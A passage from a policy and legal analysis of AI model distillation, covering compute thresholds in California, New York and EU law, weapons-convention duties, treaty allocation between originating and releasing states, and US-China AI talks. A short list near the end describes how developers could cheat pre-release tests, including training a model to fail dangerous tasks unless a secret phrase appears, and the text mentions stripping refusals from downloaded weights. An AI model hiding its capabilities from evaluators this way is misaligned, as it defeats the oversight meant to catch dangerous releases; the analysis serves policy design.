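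Recent releases don't settle the matter. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since 16 October, while the final catalogue is pending. Yet EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that Zhipu's model became downloadable that month, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November. Eight days after the draft appeared, Moonshot announced that it had removed security data. It had done so during training, so the draft can hardly have been the cause, but the authorities had been discussing limits on advanced models with other large Chinese firms since at least July.

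The American letter of June stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 through Anthropic's service, while the Chinese draft would let foreigners use a controlled model through an API and restrict only the transfer of the technology. The Chinese approach has an advantage for a weapons-assistance ban, because the provider keeps its filters and logs. But the draft would not stop an API from helping foreign customers write malware.

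China's manufacturing policy package of January 2026 encourages distillation but is not binding. Chinese law may still forbid some of the alleged methods. The unfair competition law, as amended in 2025, prohibits a business from using fraud or circumventing technical protections to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. A court would have to decide whether Claude's answers count as data that Anthropic lawfully holds. Rules from 2023 also require public generative AI services to use training data from lawful sources. Beijing could at least start with these existing rules if it wanted to act against false accounts.

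### Why compute thresholds miss a distilled model

California, New York and the European Union identify the most dangerous models partly by the amount of computation that went into training them. Distillation makes this a poor guide. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. For a student with N weights trained on D tokens, the total is

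C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a student model with 70 billion weights on 1 billion tokens of a teacher model's text takes about 6 × 70×10⁹ × 10⁹, or 4.2×10²⁰, operations. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, about 240,000 times as many. On chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, the training takes about 290 chip-hours and costs less than $600 at $2 per chip-hour.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It counts the computation used for the original training run together with any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a distiller can't leave the base model out of the total. It has no separate rule for distilled models and doesn't mention the computation a teacher model uses to generate synthetic data.

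The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market, including Chinese firms. Its preamble counts the generation of synthetic data towards the total, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 do the same. That sounds like a rule made for distillation, but it changes little in practice. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight. If the teacher used a trillion weights for each token (an invented figure), writing a billion tokens would take 2×10²¹ operations:

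| What the regulator counts | Operations | Times below 10²⁵ (EU) | Times below 10²⁶ (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the 70-billion student on 1 billion tokens | 4.2×10²⁰ | 24,000 | 240,000 |
| The same, plus the teacher's work in writing them | 2.4×10²¹ | 4,100 | 41,000 |
| Training it on 302 billion tokens, the estimate for Alibaba's exchanges | 1.3×10²³ | 79 | 790 |
| Pre-training it on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3×10²⁴ | 1.6 | 16 |
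| Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 (37 billion active weights, 14.8 trillion tokens) | 3.3×10²⁴ | 3 | 30 |

Pre-training accounts for nearly all of the total, and the teacher's contribution is too small to change the rounded figure. To reach 10²⁶ operations on purchased text alone, the distiller would need about 240 trillion tokens, which would cost $6 billion at the Claude Opus price. The last row covers R1's base model. R1's own training added comparatively little, so R1 would still have fallen below both thresholds. A model as large as Kimi K3 may well exceed the European threshold, but because of its size rather than anything it learned from Claude.

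The Commission's guidelines also include a rough test for when someone who alters another firm's model becomes responsible for it as a new provider. The alteration must use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.1×10²⁴ operations, 5,000 times as much as the distillation run used.

New York's legislature tried to regulate distillation directly in the RAISE Act. The version passed in June 2025 covered a model made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model if the distilled model's computing cost exceeded $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that closely follow California's law. Even the original clause would not have covered the $600 run unless a regulator added the cost of the base model. Enforcing it would also have required proof of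 which teacher model the developer had used.

All three laws are therefore likely to exclude a cheaply distilled model with one dangerous capability. California's legislature anticipated this problem, writing in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The European Commission can already designate a model below the EU's threshold as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. It can also order the provider to withdraw such a model from the European market, though for published weights that order would come after the first downloads.

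## Whether one state can comply with a weapons-assistance ban alone

American law mainly covers a closed model's outputs, and China's draft catalogue covers technology exports. Neither covers the whole path of a skill from the teacher model to the person who misuses the student. An international rule could, but no treaty bans AI weapons assistance as such. The nearest duties come from two weapons conventions, a Security Council resolution and the general law on what states owe each other. Their drafters had pathogens, precursor chemicals and smugglers in mind, so applying these duties to a model that answers programming questions takes some work.

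### What states have already promised

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office. Article III, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, bars states from transferring biological agents, toxins, weapons or equipment "to any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly". It also says they may not "assist, encourage, or induce" others to make or acquire them, but this clause covers only help to states, groups of states and international organisations. Read literally, Article III forbids giving a terrorist an anthrax culture but not advising the terrorist on how to grow it. The convention's review conferences have since declared that the article covers recipients at every level, including groups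 within a country.

Article IV requires each state to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production and acquisition of biological weapons on its territory and anywhere under its jurisdiction or control.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is broader on assistance. Article I forbids a state to assist "anyone", "in any way", to do what the convention prohibits. Article VII requires each state to ban people and companies from the same activities on its territory, back the ban with criminal law, and apply that law to its citizens abroad. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains that Article VI also requires each state to ensure that toxic chemicals and their precursors are used only for peaceful purposes anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. States report their measures to the OPCW, which oversees the convention.

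Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, binds every UN member, whether or not it has joined the conventions. It deals with non-state actors, meaning people and groups who act without a state's lawful authority. States must not support their attempts to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must make it a crime for anyone to assist such attempts, and must control "related materials", which the resolution defines to include technology.

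None of these covers cyberattacks. The closest treaty duty on hacking tools is in the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the United States has joined and China has not. Its parties must criminalise supplying a program designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, if the supplier intends someone to use it that way. A general model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would not meet that definition.

The remaining duty, due diligence, applies to harm of any kind. In 1946 British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Nobody proved that Albania laid the mines, but in 1949 the International Court of Justice held it responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. The court said that states have a general obligation not to knowingly let others use their territory to violate another state's rights. France, Germany and the Netherlands accept that this obligation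 is binding when the harm is done by hacking, while Britain and Israel have doubted that enough states treat it as law in such cases.

### Whether an ordinary answer is assistance

A private company's sales are not normally acts of its government. If Anthropic sells an answer to a chemistry question, the United States has not assisted anyone unless officials directed the sale. For private firms, the relevant duties are therefore those that require states to prohibit and control certain activities, under Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540.

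An ordinary answer from a model is unlikely to count as assistance under any of the conventions. Suppose a model explains how to balance a chemical equation, a laboratory trains a student model on the explanation, and a stranger later uses the student model to plan an attack. The explanation contributed something, but if such a small, unwitting contribution counted as assistance, a chemistry teacher would also have assisted any pupil who later used the lessons to plan an attack. The conventions do not specify what the helper must know, but the law of state responsibility requires a state that aids another to know the circumstances of the wrongful act. A court would probably expect something similar here.

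What a government knows can change, however. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues have shown that harmless-looking chemistry answers can raise an open model's harmful skill. If later tests showed that training on 10,000 such answers reliably produces a student model able to guide someone through making a nerve agent, a government that had read the results could hardly call bulk sales of chemistry answers innocent. The answers would still not be assistance in the ordinary sense, but the government would have more trouble showing due diligence if it let its firms sell them in bulk to unvetted customers.

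Technology controls depend on lists. Resolution 1540 covers technology that appears in treaties, multilateral arrangements or national control lists and that could be used to make the weapons. The Australia Group, whose members coordinate their chemical and biological export controls, defines technology as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a listed item. The definition excludes basic scientific research and information that is already public. An explanation of how to balance equations is neither specific nor necessary. A working production method for a listed agent might be both, but good safeguards would prevent a closed model from writing it.

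It is harder to say whether the weights of a dangerous student model count as controlled technology. If the model can reliably write out a controlled production method, a regulator could argue that the file contains the method, much as an encrypted document contains its text. But a model may produce the method only sometimes, or with errors, or only after further training. Once the developer publishes the weights, they are also public information, which is exempt, so a state that wants to treat them as controlled technology has to do so before release.

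Governments also cannot simply treat every biology answer as suspect, because Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention commits states to the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar article. If an originating state cut Chinese researchers off from ordinary scientific help, China could cite both articles against it.

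| Duty | An ordinary answer from a closed model | The weights of a student with a weapons skill |
|---|---|---|
| Biological convention, Article III | Not assistance, unless a state supplies it knowing the purpose | Possibly, if a state publishes the weights or directs a firm to |
| Biological convention, Article IV, and chemical convention, Article VII | Outside the ban | Inside it if the firm knowingly helps a weapons maker, otherwise doubtful |
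| Resolution 1540 | Not controlled technology | Controlled only if a list covers them, and only before release |
| Due diligence | Relevant only if the state knew of a serious risk and ignored it | Relevant if the state knew, or should have known, what the model could do |

Existing law therefore applies more easily to the releasing state than to the originating state, but it does not apply very well to either, so a weapons-assistance ban would have to include its own definitions.

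### Reasonable steps or a guaranteed outcome

A state meets a duty of conduct by taking reasonable steps, but it breaches a duty of result if it fails to achieve the required outcome, however hard it tried. Whether one state can comply with the ban alone depends largely on which kind of duty the ban imposes.

The International Court of Justice explained the distinction in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It described the duty to prevent genocide as one of conduct, meaning that a state need not succeed but must use all means reasonably available to it. What is reasonable depends partly on the state's influence over the people likely to commit the crime. Serbia had great influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and did nothing to stop the massacre at Srebrenica, so the court found it in breach. The court awarded no compensation for that breach because Bosnia had not shown that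 Serbia would have averted the massacre if it had tried.

This matters for distillation because causation is so hard to prove. Under the court's reasoning, a releasing state that let a firm publish an untested model could breach a duty to prevent weapons assistance even if nobody could show that a test would have stopped the attack, though the lack of proof would weaken a claim for damages.

Words that sound absolute may also create only duties of conduct. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea read a duty to "ensure" that private mining contractors follow the rules as a duty to make the best possible efforts. Riskier activities require greater efforts. The duties to "prevent" biological weapons and "ensure" peaceful uses of chemicals could be read the same way, though some lawyers think the chemical convention sets a very high standard. Even on the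 strictest reading, both conventions require results only where the state has jurisdiction or control.

A ban could go further and require that the capability be unavailable anywhere. No state could meet that duty alone. Suppose eight states have firms able to publish a dangerous model, and each state has a 90% chance of preventing this in a given year (invented figures). If the chances are independent, the chance that nobody publishes one is

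0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

If one of the eight states makes its controls perfect, the chance rises to 0.9⁷, or about 48%. That state would have done everything possible and would still be in breach more often than not. In practice, distillation makes the probabilities less independent, since a closed model sold in one country can help firms in the other seven. This gives the state with the closed model some influence over the outcome, but not control.

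### One case, three states

Suppose a firm in state X runs a closed model that refuses every weapons request. A laboratory in state Y buys a million of the model's ordinary answers about programming and chemistry, trains a student model on them and publishes the weights. Someone in state Z downloads the student model, removes its refusals and uses it to make a nerve agent.

| State | Duty of conduct | Duty of result for its own firms and territory | Duty that the skill be available nowhere |
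|---|---|---|---|
| X, where the teacher runs | Complies, if it required safeguards and acted on warnings | Complies | In breach |
| Y, where the student came out | In breach, if it required no adequate test | In breach | In breach |
| Z, where the user acted | Complies, if it criminalised and policed such weapons | In breach | In breach |

The rule in the last column is not sensible. It would put X in breach because of a release X had no power to forbid. It would also put every other party in breach, including a small country with no AI industry. A government that expects to be in breach whatever it does has little reason to spend money on compliance.

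The entries in the first column depend heavily on details. If X's firm had told its government that one customer was buying chemistry answers in enormous quantities, and the government did nothing, X's claim to have acted reasonably would be much weaker. Y would have a good defence if it had tested the model properly, including after further training by a skilled attacker, and the danger came from a technique invented afterwards. Z might have had no warning.

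Whether the laboratory used false accounts doesn't affect the weapons duty, as with the honest customer described earlier. The false accounts matter to X's firm, which can sue, and perhaps to Y's police.

Y is also responsible for the release whether or not the skill came from X's answers. Distillation affects only X's position, and only if the answers added a dangerous skill that the laboratory would otherwise have lacked, X could have known this, and X had a reasonable way to prevent it. X could use the experiment described earlier to test whether answers add such a skill in general, but not whether they did so for a particular laboratory.

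### Where to put the duty

A treaty could place duties on the originating state, on the releasing state, or on both.

An originating state could promise that its firms will refuse weapons requests, check who their large customers are, and investigate bulk collection of answers in sensitive fields. Other governments could verify part of this from outside. A foreign testing institute can open an ordinary account and send requests the model should refuse. Auditors can confirm that a provider has software for linking accounts and that somebody acts on its alerts. But no inspector can rule out that someone collected the outputs. Only the provider has the logs, which contain its customers' business, and it would strongly resist showing them to a foreign government.

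Cheating would be easy. A provider that recognised the inspectors' accounts could make its model stricter for them than for everyone else. A government could pursue Chinese distillers and overlook those from a friendly country. A firm could use a subsidiary in a state outside the treaty to serve customers the treaty would restrict. Even without cheating, a distiller that loses access to one teacher model can look for another, as Moonshot reportedly did.

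A releasing state would have to test each model before publication and forbid its release if it exceeds a fixed level of skill. The tests would need to include the kind of hostile further training that OpenAI used on gpt-oss. This duty is much easier to verify because any government can download the weights once they are public and repeat the tests. Before publication, the developer could also deposit a cryptographic hash of the tested file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing even one weight changes the code, so anyone could confirm that the published model is the one the government tested.

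The main problem is that the independent check comes after the release it was supposed to prevent. A foreign institute would need access before then. There is a partial precedent, since British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3 before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Parties to a treaty could agree on a fixed waiting period for such tests, perhaps with the model running on sealed machines in the developer's country.

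A determined developer would have several ways to cheat:

- It could train the model to fail dangerous tasks unless a secret phrase appears in the request.
- It could publish a safe model and, a month later, a small add-on that restores the skill. A rule would have to cover what the two can do together.
- It could "lose" the weights to an anonymous uploader and deny responsibility.
- It could choose easy tests, or compare the model with its competitors and not with a fixed limit, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro.

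Biology tests are hard to share even if neither government cheats, because good questions about pathogens are themselves sensitive. Neither Washington nor Beijing will want to give the other its list. They might have to exchange only their methods and results, which would leave each relying partly on the other's honesty.

To compare the allocations with invented figures, suppose developers would publish n models with a dangerous skill in a year, and pre-release tests catch each one with probability c. The chance that at least one is released is then 1 − cⁿ. Suppose also that controls in the originating states would cut n from ten to five.

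| | Ten dangerous models | Five dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Tests catch 80% | 89% | 67% |
| Tests catch 95% | 40% | 23% |

Better testing helps more than halving the number of models, and doing both helps most. The calculation assumes that each test fails independently, but if developers shared a way to hide their models' skills from the tests, all the models could pass. More importantly, a single release is enough for the ban to fail, so even the best case in the table fails about once every four years.

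It seems best to place duties on both states, with the heavier one on the releasing state. This would also be easier to negotiate than either duty alone, which would fall mostly on one country, because American firms run most of the leading closed models and Chinese firms publish the strongest open ones. But each government could answer every accusation by pointing to the other's failure. To prevent this, a treaty would have to judge the two duties separately, so that X's careless safeguards would not excuse Y's untested release, or vice versa.

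### The centrifuge designs from the Netherlands

In a well-known case, the Netherlands lost control of weapons-relevant knowledge held by its own industry. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work in 1972 for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. In 1974 he helped translate German centrifuge documents into Dutch. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and a list of suppliers, and built an enrichment programme that led to Pakistan's nuclear weapons. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

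The Netherlands resembles state X in the example. It had no wish to help Pakistan build a bomb, and the knowledge left through someone its own industry had let in. Its legal duties were also limited. It ratified the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in May 1975, and the treaty's export clause covers materials and equipment, not designs. The Netherlands failed completely if it had a duty of result to keep the designs from reaching anyone else. If it had a duty of conduct, whether it failed depends on what officials knew. Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister at the time and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the Dutch authorities had suspected Khan in 1975 and let him go at the CIA's request. If that is right, the Dutch failure was much clearer than if Khan had deceived them.

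Pakistan was already enriching uranium when a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, so the prosecution came too late to prevent this. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 1985 because the authorities had not properly served the summons.

Once Pakistan had the centrifuge designs, nothing the Netherlands did at home could keep them from being sold on to Libya. Other states stopped the Libyan programme, in part by seizing a ship carrying centrifuge parts in October 2003. The following April, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, partly in response to Khan's network. The resolution put duties on every state because duties on the original holders had not been enough. Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a weapons-assistance ban that relied on the states where models are released would have the same gap if a country with a capable laboratory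 stayed outside it.

The comparison with Khan fails partly because he took the designs themselves, which is more like stealing a model's weights than distilling it. Also, nobody could have built a centrifuge from a million answers about metalworking, but training a student model on ordinary answers about programming may well make it better at hacking.

A centrifuge design is also useless without special steel, bearings, vacuum equipment and uranium. Khan's customers had to buy these, and inspectors could look for the purchases. The same is partly true of a biological or chemical weapon, whose maker still needs DNA or precursors. Someone who downloads a model for hacking needs only a computer powerful enough to run it, or money to rent one.

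Finally, Khan sold to a few governments in secret over many years, whereas a developer that publishes weights gives them to everyone on the same day, with no shipment for other states to seize. These differences strengthen the case for acting before the release and make it less likely that other states could repair a failure afterwards, as they did with Libya.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

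The two governments have mostly discussed distillation and AI safety separately. In the Chengdu talks of July 2026, they discussed distillation as possible theft of intellectual property, according to AsiaOne. Even a firm Chinese promise on those terms would not have covered a dangerous model trained on honestly acquired data.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the safety talks began with an agreement at the Beijing summit in May. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)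 reports no major breakthroughs.

Distillation could come up in this dialogue. China's commerce ministry mentioned the planned talks when it rejected the American accusations in September, according to Xinhua. But neither government has announced a bargain like the one Just Security proposed, in which the United States would hold back sanctions in return for verifiable commitments.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more promising subject on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". A duty on releasing states would require such testing, and shared methods would make it harder for either side to choose easy tests. But exchanging practices doesn't oblige anyone to test a model or hold back one that fails. The incident channel is vaguer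 still. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The channel would be most useful if one government could warn the other about a dangerous model before its release, since a later alert would only give defenders a head start.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's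 *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the most definite outcome. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That rule restrains governments' own use of AI and doesn't cover a private user who asks a downloaded model for help with a weapon. Distillation appears neither in Xinhua's account of the meeting nor in Bessent's reported remarks. Bessent called some Chinese models "dangerous" because attackers use them, and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. A lead may help defenders find and fix flaws first, but it doesn't remove a model that attackers already have. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

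Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The checks could include tests of open-weight models before release, if China and the United States agreed to them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Pre-training the 70-billion-parameter model in the previous section's example takes about six times that much, so the limit would stop new base models of that size. It would not by itself stop anyone from fine-tuning a base model that is already public on a billion tokens of a teacher's text, which takes less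 than a two-thousandth of the permitted amount. To cover distillation, a treaty built on computing limits would also need a rule about the capabilities of published models.
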